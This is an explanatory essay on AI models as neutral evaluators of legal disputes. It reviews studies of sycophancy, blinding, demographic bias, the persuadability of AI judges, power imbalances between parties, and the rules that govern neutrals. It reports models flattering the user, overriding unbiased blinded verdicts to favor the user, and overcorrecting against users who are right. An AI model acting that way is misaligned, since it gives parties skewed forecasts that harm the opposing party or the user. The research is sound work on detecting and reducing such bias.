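Christian and Mazor tried to remove the bias with three instructions, telling the models not to be sycophantic, to ignore the fact that one party was the user, or to answer as if they didn't know which party was the user. Qwen still favored the user by more than 11 logits every time. GPT-4.1's bias toward the user fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 logits under most instructions, but "Do not be sycophantic" made it favor the other party by 5.94 logits. A developer who added that sentence to an evaluator might think it had fixed the bias, when the evaluator now favored the party it wasn't talking to.

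More careful wording may work better. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) tested six models and also found that a plain instruction against sycophancy helped only moderately and could backfire. They then taught the models to consider what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite. This brought sycophancy close to zero, and the models still responded to real evidence. The method would be worth trying on disputes, but the test measured how models react to a user's wording of a claim, and an evaluator also has to weigh two competing accounts.

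### A copy that does not know who is asking

Developers can withhold the user's identity from a separate copy of the model, just as they can withhold a party's secrets. Christian and Mazor did this by replacing "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". They then gave the blinded copy's verdict to the original model, which had access to the user's identity, and let it make the final decision.

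Giving the models a blinded verdict worked much better than any instruction. Qwen followed the verdict in 85% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 79%, and the bias toward the user fell sharply. It didn't disappear, because both models tended to follow the verdict more often when it favored the user. GPT-4.1 followed it 83% of the time when it favored the user and 76% when it didn't. The models sometimes replaced the unbiased verdict with one the user would prefer. Christian and Mazor describe some of these reversals as knowing sycophancy, though "knowing" may not be the right word.

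An evaluator can avoid this last step by using the blinded copy's forecast unchanged. The copy that talks to the user could explain the forecast but not alter it. The developer should also build the blinding into the system instead of letting the model decide when to use it. When the researchers gave the models a tool for consulting a fresh copy, Qwen almost never used it for disputes, and GPT-4.1 often sent too little information for the copy to judge the case.

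Real files are harder to blind than two tidy paragraphs. If the builder uploads forty of his own emails and a two-line summary of the owner's defense, any reader can guess who supplied them. The evaluator could replace "my client" with "the claimant" and remove the upload history, but it can't disguise a one-sided file. If a model that has the user's identity makes the replacements, it might also soften a bad fact. Ordinary software that changes only names and pronouns would be safer where it works.

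The blinded copy shouldn't have access to earlier conversations with the user either. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, asked two models to summarize 200 Swiss court judgments for readers in different legal roles. Summaries for lawyers on either side of a case left out more than summaries for judges and favored the lawyer's client, even when the prompt told the model to address the opposing arguments. Part of this was because the prompts also asked for arguments that supported the client, and the difference in one overall bias score was only about half a point out of ten. But Cho and colleagues worry that a model could infer the reader's role from past conversations and adapt its summaries without being asked. A law firm that always acts for respondents could then receive evaluations that favor respondents without knowing it.

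### Race and gender

Christian and Mazor ran a similar experiment on race and gender. They took 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or give a promotion, and wrote each one for men and women of four races. This gave 520 prompts, plus 65 versions that mentioned neither. Adding race and gender moved the answer by an average of 1.34 logits for Qwen and 3.85 for GPT-4.1. A shift of 3.85 logits would turn even odds into about 47 to 1.

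An answer can change like this without consistently favoring anyone. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which changes the user's nationality in questions about conflicts between countries, counts such changes separately from shifts toward or away from the user's country. In Christian and Mazor's results, some of the changes did have a consistent direction, with both models favoring Black people and Qwen also favoring women. Those were two models' decisions about one person at a time, so the direction could easily be different in a dispute over a contract.

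Instructions reduced the consistent preferences somewhat but made individual answers worse.

| What the model received | Qwen: distance from the blinded answer | GPT-4.1: distance from the blinded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Do not discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| A request to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
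| A cleaned version added to the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The last row is the most useful for anyone building an evaluator. Each model had a version of the case without race or gender and was told to consider only that version. Neither model then showed a detectable preference for any group, but their answers were still far from those of a model that had never seen the information, so deleting a party's name halfway through a conversation is not enough. When the researchers instead gave each model the answer from a separate blinded copy, both models mostly followed it. Their answers came closer to the blinded ones than with no instruction, and they no longer significantly favored any group.

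Blinding the evaluator to which side is asking never hides anything that affects who should win, but blinding it to a party's race or gender sometimes does. An evaluator can't assess a claim that an employer passed over a woman for promotion because of her sex if the file hides her sex. It has to keep that fact and check for bias in other ways, for instance by changing only the race of a party whose race is irrelevant to the claim.

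### When favoring the user costs someone else

A model might favor the user less if it were clear that doing so would hurt another person. Ben Natan and Tsur (2026) tested this with bets in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*. The user and a friend had given different answers to a factual question, such as how many ribs people have, and the model had to say who won. The researchers used 100 questions, varied whose answer came first, and repeated every prompt 50 times. The user was right half the time, so an unbiased model would pick the user in 50% of the bets.

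| Model | Picks the user when the user is right | Picks the user when the user is wrong | Picks the user overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 94% | 18% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 21% | 53% |
| Mistral Large | 85% | 6% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 3% | 43% |

When a user had a bet with a friend, Gemini and GPT-4o favored the user even at the friend's expense. Claude and Mistral overcorrected. They rarely let a user win with a wrong answer, but they denied the win to about one in six users who were right. The overcorrection disappeared when there was no bet and the user just asked "Am I right?" Ben Natan and Tsur speculate that the people who rated answers during training had guidelines that stressed fairness to others, but they didn't test this.

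Overcorrection against the user would be even harder to notice in an evaluator than flattery because, like shading, it would produce more settlements. But if only the claimant used the system, she would settle for too little. An evaluator should aim for no tilt at all and should not treat a small tilt against the user as a safety margin.

The models also favored whichever answer came last. When the user was wrong, Gemini still picked the user's answer 12.5% of the time if it came first and 23.9% if it came second. An evaluator that always puts its user's submission last could add this effect to any sycophancy. Running the blinded file in both orders and averaging the forecasts takes little extra work and removes most of the order effect.

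### Newer models

All of these models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the swapped-side test on current ones. The best recent evidence comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They wrote 60 messages in which a user describes a decision and mentions leaning one way, then sent them to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model, on average, raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The imbalance has shown no clear trend since 2024, and giving three of the models more time to reason made little difference. This is a milder fault than siding with the user outright, but it suggests the problem has not gone away as models have improved.

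Legal tests have produced similar results. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) had 26 models interview simulated clients from 461 Chinese and American court cases and write a legal analysis, then compared each analysis with what the court had found. In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 recorded 95% of the relevant facts and invented nothing, but it interpreted only 10% of them correctly. It had accepted the client's theory that his employer had underpaid him without first checking whether any contract or policy entitled him to the bonus.

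Zhang and colleagues call this professionally packaged error. It is hard to tell how much of it was sycophancy, because even the best model, GPT-5.5, scored only 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning, and a model can misjudge a case because it reasons poorly. The models were also playing the client's lawyer. But a neutral evaluator that learns about a dispute by interviewing one side could make the same mistake in a report that looks thorough.

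### What agreement does to the parties

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied personal conflicts, where there is often no money at stake. It found that 11 models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. It also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the writer was at fault in all of the selected posts, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

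To see how this affects people, they had 800 participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either affirmed their actions or did not. On a seven-point scale, those with the affirming AI rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The effects were larger in an experiment with 804 people who read about imaginary conflicts. In the *Science* version, published under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) put the excess affirmation at 49% and report three experiments with 2,405 people in all.

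A party who feels more in the right may refuse to settle even when the forecast is accurate, because they may still think the likely award is unfair. Suppose an evaluator gives the builder an honest forecast of 35% but adds that the owner treated him badly and that anyone would be angry. The builder may believe the forecast and still refuse a reasonable offer.

An evaluator can also favor the side it is talking to by leaving things out. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the affirming AI was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists such omissions as a form of sycophancy, along with matching the user's level of certainty. It also lists an opposite fault, hedging a correct claim to avoid seeming dismissive of people who aren't in the conversation. An evaluator makes that mistake if it calls a hopeless defense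 "arguable" out of politeness to the absent respondent.

### Evidence that sycophantic advice can still help

Conlon and Schwardmann also ran an experiment whose results surprised most experts. They asked 1,500 people to make a series of decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger, and how much tax someone owed. People first said which way they were leaning. Then they either talked to an AI for about three minutes or went straight to the decision.

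The AI was sycophantic, with 62% of its arguments favoring the user's leaning. Talking to it still brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Without the AI they were about one standard deviation apart, so the conversation closed roughly a fifth of the gap. People also became more accurate on questions with a right answer. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the AI to push people further apart.

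If a chatbot closed a fifth of the 40-point gap in the $100,000 dispute, the parties would be 32 points apart. They could settle at 30, so even this flawed advice would bring them close to a settlement.

This result conflicts less with Cheng and colleagues' findings than it first seems, because the two studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeable AI with a more critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable AI with no AI. Agreeable advice can be better than no advice and still be worse than neutral advice. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the AI to be more supportive, 77% of its arguments favored the user's leaning and nearly all of the benefit vanished. Someone whose only alternative is no advice may well be better off with a chatbot, but a court choosing an evaluator should compare the AI with a neutral evaluator.

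It's also unclear whether the result applies to disputes. Participants in the experiment had no opponent, grievance or lawyer, and had only just formed their leanings. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identities are involved, and mention conflicts between groups as a possible example.

### Why the parties cannot judge neutrality

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect an AI to flatter them and adjust for it. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings, which fits this explanation. Similarly, a claimant who knew that an evaluator added 15 points could subtract them.

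But people don't seem to be good at noticing this bias. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased, although the sycophantic ones made their views more extreme and more certain. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, the change in views came mainly from the one-sided choice of facts, while validation made the conversations enjoyable. An evaluator could therefore stop validating people and still mislead them with the facts it selects. Parties may be even less likely to allow for bias in a product described as neutral.

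Satisfaction ratings therefore can't measure neutrality. In the $100,000 dispute, an honest forecast of 55% is 25 points below the claimant's own estimate and 15 points above the respondent's. A system that tilts its forecast 15 points toward whichever side it is talking to would be only 10 points below the claimant's estimate and would match the respondent's exactly. Both sides would probably rate the biased system as fairer, so high ratings from both wouldn't show that a system is neutral. Complaints from both sides wouldn't prove neutrality either, because a careless evaluator would also annoy both.

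People don't always rate a more flattering AI higher. Participants in the studies by Cheng and colleagues rated the agreeing AI's answers about 9% higher in quality, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-supportive AI slightly less useful than the ordinary one. People may like some agreement but dislike too much. Either way, the rating measures how the conversation felt, so a developer who trains an evaluator on its users' ratings risks teaching it to favor them. Courts and developers can use ratings to check whether the explanations were clear, but to check whether the forecasts are neutral, they have to submit the same file once as each side and compare the forecasts.

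## Disputes between a strong party and a weak one

When a company faces a worker or a tenant, the company usually has the better lawyer, more records of past settlements, and enough money to wait two years for a decision. An evaluator that treats both sides alike can carry these advantages into the forecast or the settlement, even if its forecast ignores race and gender and is the same whichever side submits the file.

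### The better argument

Persuadability is how much an AI judge's answer depends on who argued a side and how well, with the law and facts held fixed. A judge needs some persuadability, or letting the parties argue would be pointless. Too much favors whichever side can pay for the best advocate.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured it with 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The judges in all of them had disagreed about the result, so a competent lawyer could defend either answer. The experiment went as follows:

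1. Four "advocate" models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) read a summary of each case and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides.
2. A "judge" model read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates. It then named the party that should win.
3. The researchers repeated this with 20 judge set-ups, for about 24,000 decisions in all.

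They assigned the advocates to sides at random, so a judge that paid no attention to the quality of the argument would let each advocate win half the time. For any two advocates,

persuadability = |wins of one − wins of the other| / (2 × number of trials)

If the stronger advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. The scale runs from 0 to 0.5.

Stronger advocates had an advantage with every judge, winning between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest (usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o), it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. The large commercial models were among the less easily swayed judges, with averages of 60% to 63%. In an evenly balanced $100,000 dispute, a judge with a 60% average would give the claimant a 60% chance of winning with the better advocate and 40% with the worse one, a $20,000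 difference in the claim's expected value.

A percentage forecast would probably move less than this. The judges had to name a winner and all of these cases were close, so a small shift could flip the result. The models are also about a year old.

A low score can also be misleading. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average, but it changed its decision in 58% of trials when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. It seems to have resisted the better argument mainly because it couldn't identify which one was better. Among the other judges, reversing the order changed between 11% and 38% of decisions. Some of those changes were random. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which changed 11%, also gave varying answers to identical prompts that contained no arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was very consistent on those prompts but still changed 16% to 18% of its decisions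 when the order changed, which is another reason to run each file in both orders.

The judges behaved differently when given only one side's argument. The researchers had each judge decide a case without any arguments, then gave it an argument for the opposite result. GPT-5.1 and Gemini changed their answers in fewer than 20% of trials, while most of the smaller models changed theirs in more than 70%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 11% to 18% of its answers when given only the new argument, but 55% to 66% when the prompt also included its earlier answer and presented the argument as the user's reply. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy. It matters for the weaker party, who may not know how to argue back after a bad forecast, or even that they can.

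### Legal content, style and human judges

It would be less worrying if the stronger advocates won because they found legal points that the others missed. To test this, the researchers gave advocates the arguments that the real lawyers had made. When an advocate with these arguments faced the same model without them, it won more often in all eight pairings of advocate and judge. GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, won about 61% of the time with the arguments, and GPT-5.1 won about 54%. Legal content therefore matters, and it helped the weaker advocate more.

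Even when every advocate had the real arguments, the gap between strong and weak advocates barely narrowed. The judges seem to respond to something besides the arguments, perhaps style or structure. An evaluator could have one model restate both sides' arguments in the same plain form and add any obvious point that either side left out, then have another model forecast the outcome. Nobody appears to have tested whether this works.

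Human readers did not clearly share the AI judges' preferences. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and picked the one in each pair they thought more likely to persuade a judge. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, but neither ranked GPT-4o last, whereas the AI judges consistently did. However, the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 pairs, and guessing would have produced about 90 agreements, so their choices are too unreliable to show that the AI judges were wrong.

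Suttle told the legal news site Legal Futures that it is undesirable for an advocate's quality to affect results this much (*Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*). That may be so, but human judges also respond to good advocates, and the experiment doesn't measure how much. Suttle and Lillis say the right comparison is with senior lawyers and judges. Posner and Saran were able to compare their models with judges on the war crimes appeal.

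A proper comparison would give human judges the same summaries and arguments, with the advocates and the order assigned at random. Reliably telling a 60% win rate from a 70% one would take about 350 decisions from each group. Thirty judges deciding a dozen short cases each would supply that many, but more judges would be safer because decisions by the same judge tend to be alike. The test should also include easier cases with a settled answer, to show whether good advocacy leads judges toward that answer or away from it.

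If human judges turn out to be just as persuadable, an accurate forecast has to account for that. A tenant who appears alone against an experienced lawyer would then have a worse chance of winning than her case deserves. The evaluator could tell her that she has about a 55% chance with a competent lawyer and 40% without one, if it had results from similar cases to support both figures. Having both would help her decide whether a lawyer is worth the fee, while the 40% figure alone would only make her case look weak.

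### What the law promises and what people collect

A forecast based on past recoveries also reflects the reasons weak parties recovered little. In the Mexico City Labor Court, dismissed workers collected about half of the legal minimum on average. One reason was that employers avoided paying judgments, but Sadka and colleagues describe others. Employers often paid wages in cash, so a worker could struggle to prove the wage or even that the job existed. Some employers made new workers sign an undated letter of resignation and filled in the date after firing them. Workers collected something in only 24% of the cases that ended in a judgment. In those cases they received 170% of the legal minimum on average, so the average across all judgments was about 41% of the minimum.

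The worker on the sample sheet had a legal minimum of 44,110 pesos and an expected settlement of 26,052 pesos. If the evaluator tells her only the legal minimum, she may refuse 26,000 pesos and end up with nothing, as about nine in ten similar workers did when they didn't settle. She needs to know her likely recovery to judge an offer.

If the evaluator tells her only how much she is likely to recover, though, she may mistake that for what the law entitles her to, since most workers in the survey did not know their basic entitlement. She also won't learn that proof of her wages could improve her position. And the employer benefits from other employers' evasion, because the less past workers collected, the lower her estimate will be and the less she will accept.

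This could get worse over time. Suppose employers use each forecast as a ceiling and workers settle for 10% less. If developers then retrain the model on those settlements, three rounds would lower a forecast of 26,052 pesos to about 19,000, with no change in the law or in the workers' cases. Developers can avoid this by withholding forecasts in some disputes, as the experiment did, and training the model on those.

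The evaluator should state both the predicted outcome and the legal minimum. Enrique Seira told CSAE that the researchers gave parties both figures so they would have the complete picture, although in the second phase only the employers' sheet included the legal minimum. A worker who sees the legal minimum might hold out for it and lose a good settlement. Same-day settlements still rose in the first phase, when both sides saw it, but no group in that phase received the prediction alone, so the separate effect of showing the legal minimum is unknown.

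It would help most to explain the gap between the two numbers:

> The law entitles this worker to at least 44,110 pesos if the dismissal was unfair. Similar workers who settle receive about 26,000. Most who do not settle collect nothing, because they cannot prove their case or the employer does not pay. This worker has bank records of her wages, which most workers in the past cases lacked.

The last sentence shows her where she may do better than the average. Giving the same text to the employer reveals that evasion often works, but a lawyer who handles these cases every week already knows that, so leaving that fact out would mainly keep it from the worker.

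### Parties who have been here before

In a 1974 essay, the law professor Marc Galanter divided litigants into one-shotters, who seldom go to court, and repeat players, who go often. Repeat players tend to be wealthy institutions, according to Advicenow's summary of the essay, *Why the "haves" come out ahead*. They know the procedure and can spread their risk over many cases. They can also settle the cases they expect to lose and fight the ones likely to produce a helpful precedent.

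Software has strengthened these advantages. In *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field*, Engstrom (2023) describes Colossus, a program that most large American property and casualty insurers have used to value injury claims. An adjuster enters the injury, the treatment and the identity of the claimant's lawyer, and the program recommends a settlement range. At some insurers, the adjuster needs a supervisor's approval to offer more. The consulting firm McKinsey found that payments fell by about 20% at the Allstate offices using Colossus.

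Some of that drop may be fair, since the program makes valuations more consistent and probably reduces payments for fraudulent or inflated claims. But some insurers reportedly left large settlements out of the data or lowered the program's results by 10% to 20%. The claimant can't check whether this happened, because the insurer holds the settlement records.

Engstrom also describes software that Walmart developed with a law firm and a technology company, which reportedly predicts how a case will end and what it will cost to fight. A company with such a tool can settle the claims that are strong and take the weak ones to judgment. This makes it even riskier to train a forecasting model only on decided cases. Suppose a company faces 50 claims with a 70% chance of success and 50 with a 20% chance. If it settles all the strong ones, the public record will show claimants winning about 20% of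 the time. A model trained on that record, without data on how strong each claim was, will forecast 20% for someone whose real chance is 70%.

One-shotters do have some information of their own, and a well-informed company sometimes gains by sharing what it knows to avoid a pointless trial. A neutral evaluator that gives both sides the same forecast should narrow the gap further. Engstrom doubts that governments will build prediction tools for the public, but the Mexico City court did something similar. Employers there register nearly all settlements with the court to stop the worker from suing again, so the researchers could see what workers had received. American courts lack this advantage, because about half of personal injury claims by people with lawyers settle before anyone files a lawsuit, and the amounts usually stay private. An evaluator that gets its settlement data from insurers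 should tell claimants that.

### Using a simulated decision as a threat

A repeat player can also practice on the evaluator. The American Arbitration Association lists "testing strategies" among the uses of its Resolution Simulator. This is reasonable for a lawyer to do, but it favors whoever can afford the most tests. Suppose the true forecast is 55%, and rewording the arguments moves each result up or down by about 5 points (one standard deviation). The best of 20 runs would average about 64%, even though the case had not improved.

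A company that runs hundreds of disputes through the same model can learn what it tends to favor, but a person with one dispute has no way to find out. In the experiment by Suttle and Lillis, all four set-ups of the Qwen models favored the advocate who made more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favored the one who made fewer.

The user can then show the best result to the other side. Wolters Kluwer warns that a party with more resources could use a non-binding assessment to press its opponent into a bad settlement. Requiring both sides' consent, as SCC Express does, reduces the risk. In the $100,000 dispute, the claimant's papers alone supported a 75% forecast, compared with 55% on the full evidence. A respondent who believes the 75% forecast will pay up to $90,000 to settle instead of $70,000. An insurer's lawyer would ask what was in the file, but someone without a lawyer may see a reasoned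 decision from a well-known arbitration provider and assume the case is over.

The provider could give anyone who receives a simulated decision free access to the file behind it, a chance to add documents and arguments, and a new run with both sides' material. A user who doesn't want the opponent to see the file can keep the decision private. Letting recipients respond makes more sense than banning users from showing the result to anyone, which would be hard to enforce and would stop honest parties from using it to start a conversation.

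### A party who cannot wait

Even if both sides have good lawyers and believe the same accurate forecast, the one who needs money sooner will accept less. Suppose both believe that the claimant in the $100,000 dispute has a 55% chance of winning. A decision is two years away, and each side must soon spend $15,000 to continue. The respondent discounts future money at 5% a year. A claimant with savings might do the same, but the median dismissed worker surveyed by Sadka and colleagues discounted it at 50% a year. The claimant's minimum is

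$55,000 / (1 + discount rate)² − $15,000

| Claimant | Claimant's minimum | Respondent's maximum | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can wait (5% a year) | $34,900 | $64,900 | $49,900 |
| Needs money now (50% a year) | $9,400 | $64,900 | $37,200 |

The second claimant has an equally strong case but would receive $12,700 less if the two sides settled at the midpoint. She would receive even less if the respondent knew how badly she needed the money. If she can't raise the $15,000, she can't continue, and a respondent who knows this has little reason to offer anything.

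She still gains by settling for $37,200, which leaves her $27,800 better off than if she had continued. An early forecast can therefore help poor claimants even when it leads to modest settlements. Many people injured in car accidents are in her position. According to Engstrom, the median jury award in an American car accident case was $17,000 in 2005, which would earn the claimant's lawyer about $5,500. Few lawyers can afford to try many cases for that, so the threat of a trial is weak. McKinsey advised Allstate to "win by exploiting the economics of the practice of law."

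An evaluator can't make the claimant richer, but it can avoid making her position worse. If it asks each side privately for its limit and proposes the midpoint, it will recommend $37,200 for her and $49,900 for the claimant with savings. Any proposal should therefore start from the forecast and use the same discount rate for both sides. The evaluator should also keep her need for money out of the common report. Offering to take less in return for fast payment can be a good trade, but it reveals that she is short of cash, so the choice to raise it should be hers.

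A private note to the claimant can cover what she would lose by waiting and whether legal aid or a faster procedure is available. The respondent should get a note on the same subjects, because sometimes the respondent is short of money, as when a small builder faces a claim from a large developer.

### Helping a party who has no lawyer

Suppose the claimant in the $100,000 dispute, who has a lawyer, sued after the legal deadline. The respondent has no lawyer and hasn't noticed the missed deadline. In many courts, he loses that defense if he fails to raise it. The evaluator can tell from the dates in the file that the claimant sued too late.

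In *Ethical Pitfalls of Mediating with Self Represented Litigants*, the Contra Costa County Bar Association writes that most human mediators would never point out the late filing and advise the respondent against settling, though some will explain what a filing deadline is and let him work out whether it applies. Florida ethics opinions bar mediators from pointing out claims that a party has missed, according to *How Do You Deal With This* (Marsee, 2019). An ethics opinion from the State Bar of Michigan says that no party may rely on a lawyer acting as a neutral to protect its interests.

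There are good reasons to hold back like this. The claimant agreed to a neutral, and her claim might become worthless because the neutral helped her opponent. Other parties with a hidden weakness would refuse to take part, leaving their opponents without an evaluation. The respondent might also treat the evaluator as his lawyer and stop looking for other defenses. It's often unclear which side needs help, since a party with a careless lawyer can be worse off than a well-prepared party without one.

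The argument for telling the respondent about the deadline is that he can't make an informed choice otherwise. He may pay $60,000 to settle a claim that a court would have dismissed. *Informed Consent in Mediation* (Graham, 2014) summarizes a 2014 article in which the law professor Michael Colatrella looks for ways to help such parties make informed choices while the mediator stays impartial.

The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 518* (2025) requires a lawyer acting as a mediator to tell parties without lawyers that the mediator does not represent them. It also warns mediators against misleading statements, according to the ABA Journal's *If mediating for unrepresented parties, lawyer must explain role clearly*. But a disclaimer may not change much if the mediator also predicts the outcome, because the party is likely to remember the prediction better. The American Arbitration Association's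 *Taking ABA Ethics Opinion 518 for a Test Drive* describes a hypothetical mediator who tells a claimant that she isn't his lawyer and that the choice is his. She then adds that, after 35 years as a judge, she expects him to lose an upcoming motion, and that the other side is offering $10,000.

An evaluator can't keep quiet as easily as a mediator can, because it has to give a forecast. Suppose the claimant has a 5% chance if the respondent raises the deadline and a 55% chance if he doesn't, and there is a 30% chance that he will discover it in time. The honest forecast is 40% (0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 55%). The evaluator can't explain that figure without mentioning the deadline. If it leaves the deadline out, the respondent will think that 40% reflects the strength of the claim. If it says 55%, it ignores the chance that he will discover the deadline.

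The fairest solution is to tell both sides what is missing, in the same words and before the forecast. The evaluator could start every case of a given type with the same list of questions, such as when the events happened, when the claimant sued, what the deadline is, and whether either side has documents that the other hasn't seen. An AI system can do this in every case at almost no cost, so neither side can complain that the evaluator singled it out. If something unusual turns up later, the common report could say:

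> Neither side has addressed whether the claimant sued in time. Her chance of winning is about 55% if she did, and about 5% if she did not and the respondent raises the point. Each side has seven days to respond.

This will usually help the weaker party more, much as the real lawyers' arguments helped GPT-4o more than GPT-5.1. But the evaluator would do the same for a company that had overlooked a defense. It doesn't tell either side whether to settle, and it can report a missing document to both in the same way.

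The evaluator should explain this practice before either side agrees to take part, because the claimant could still fairly object if she learned of it only after the evaluator had revealed the missed deadline. Where evaluation is voluntary, some claimants whose cases have a fatal flaw will then decline it, and their opponents will lose its benefit. That is a real drawback, but otherwise the evaluator would knowingly let a party pay for a claim that a court would probably dismiss.

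## Written rules for what the evaluator says

Human mediators and evaluators already work under written rules, and an AI evaluator's rules can start from those. The existing rules leave some gaps, mostly because the people who wrote them assumed the neutral would be a person, and usually a lawyer who could lose their license.

### Rules for human neutrals

In 2005 the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution issued the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators*. The standards require mediators to be impartial, meaning free from favoritism, bias and prejudice. They also require self-determination, meaning that the parties make their own free and informed choices. Mediators must not undermine this to raise their settlement rate. An AI evaluator should follow both principles, but they are too general to test it against. For example,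 a developer whose system tilts five points toward its user could sincerely deny any favoritism.

Under the standards, mediators must also avoid conflicts of interest, including any from a relationship with a party. An AI model has no former clients, but the company that runs it may sell the same system to an insurer on one side of the dispute.

The San Francisco court's rules are more specific. An evaluator must assess each side's case, explain the reasoning, and help the parties estimate the cost of continuing the case and plan how to exchange the information they still need. Evaluators take the same oath as federal judges and must step aside on the same grounds. A party who thinks an evaluator has broken the rules can complain to a designated magistrate judge without the trial judge finding out.

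The Northern District of California forbids mediators to pass on what a party tells them in confidence before a session, but its evaluation rules contain no such ban. They bar disclosure to the trial judge and to people outside the lawsuit, but not to the other side. A human evaluator would presumably keep the confidence anyway, but a developer shouldn't rely on software to follow an unwritten custom. The court also gives its neutrals legal immunity because their work resembles a judge's, and it's unclear whether a software company could claim it.

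The ethics opinion that requires lawyer-mediators to explain their role also gives the clearest guidance on wording. The American Bar Association reasons that lawyers have some leeway to exaggerate when they negotiate but not when they mediate, because the parties are likely to believe a neutral. This is a change from 2006, when its ethics committee suggested that mediators need not be more truthful than negotiating lawyers. The mediator can predict how a court will rule on an issue, but can't tell a party that a settlement is in that party's best interest. The mediator also can't say "this is the best offer the opposing party will make" while knowing that it isn't.

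An AI evaluator could follow all of this advice. But the opinion applies to lawyers, and if it is the AI that tells a claimant she won't get a better offer, it may be hard to identify a lawyer who has broken the rule.

### AI rules in Europe and in arbitration

The EU's AI Act requires developers and users of "high-risk" systems to manage risks, keep records and provide human oversight, among other things. The Act treats AI as high-risk if a court uses it to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. Point 8(a) of Annex III, which Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) quotes, extends this to AI "used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". Recital 61, one of the Act's explanatory notes, adds that the outcome must "produce legal effects for the parties".

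An evaluator's opinion has no legal effect, so these duties probably won't apply to most AI evaluators. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude any procedure that ends in a voluntary agreement or a non-binding recommendation. They also exclude tools that parties and their lawyers use themselves, and these seem to include the AAA's Resolution Simulator. The guidelines were still a draft in late August.

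Some evaluations could still count as high-risk. Findings in SCC Express are binding if the parties agree, so a Neutral who used AI to reach them might fall under the Act. A court that ran its own AI evaluator would have to keep the forecasts away from its judges, because the Act covers AI that assists a judge's reasoning.

The duties for systems like these now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendment that postponed them took effect on July 27, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports.

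It makes sense to regulate a binding award more strictly than an opinion anyone can ignore. But a claimant who signs a bad settlement because of a bad forecast has lost as much as one who receives a bad judgment, and she usually can't appeal. Consumers have some extra protection under 2025 amendments to a separate directive on consumer disputes. The European Commission notes that parties must be told about automated decision-making and can ask for human review of the outcome. The amendments also cover steps that influence the decision, so they might apply to a forecast.

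Guidance from arbitration bodies relies on a human making the final decision. In its 2025 guideline, the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators tells arbitrators not to hand their decisions over to AI. The American Arbitration Association's *AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) says that a human makes the final decision when its AI Arbitrator is used, and that a governance committee oversees its AI systems. In guidelines from 2023, CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, describes AI as a complement to human mediators, not a substitute.

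This safeguard doesn't carry over to an AI evaluator. After the evaluator gives a forecast, the only humans who decide anything are the parties, who are the least able to tell whether the forecast is biased.

Responsibility is also easier to assign for an AI evaluation than for an arbitration. Aceris Law's *Who Bears Responsibility for AI in Arbitration?* (2026) describes a letter in which sixteen arbitral institutions, including the AAA and the SCC, objected to the Commission's draft. They argued that the duties should fall on the arbitrators who decide a case, not on the institution that administers it. A provider of AI evaluations couldn't use that argument, because its system gives the evaluation directly to the parties, without an arbitrator.

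### Whether a neutral can have an opinion

Some mediators would object to any rules for giving forecasts because they think a neutral shouldn't give forecasts at all. In 1996 the law professors Kimberlee Kovach and Lela Love called "evaluative" mediation an oxymoron. An opinion about who would win nearly always helps one side, and the other side may stop trusting the mediator. Parties who expect an opinion also tend to spend the session trying to persuade the mediator instead of working out a solution with each other.

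Defenders of evaluation reply that many parties hire a mediator because they want an opinion. They also argue that parties can't make an informed choice about settling without some idea of what a court would do. And an unwelcome opinion isn't necessarily biased, since a judge can rule against someone and still be impartial.

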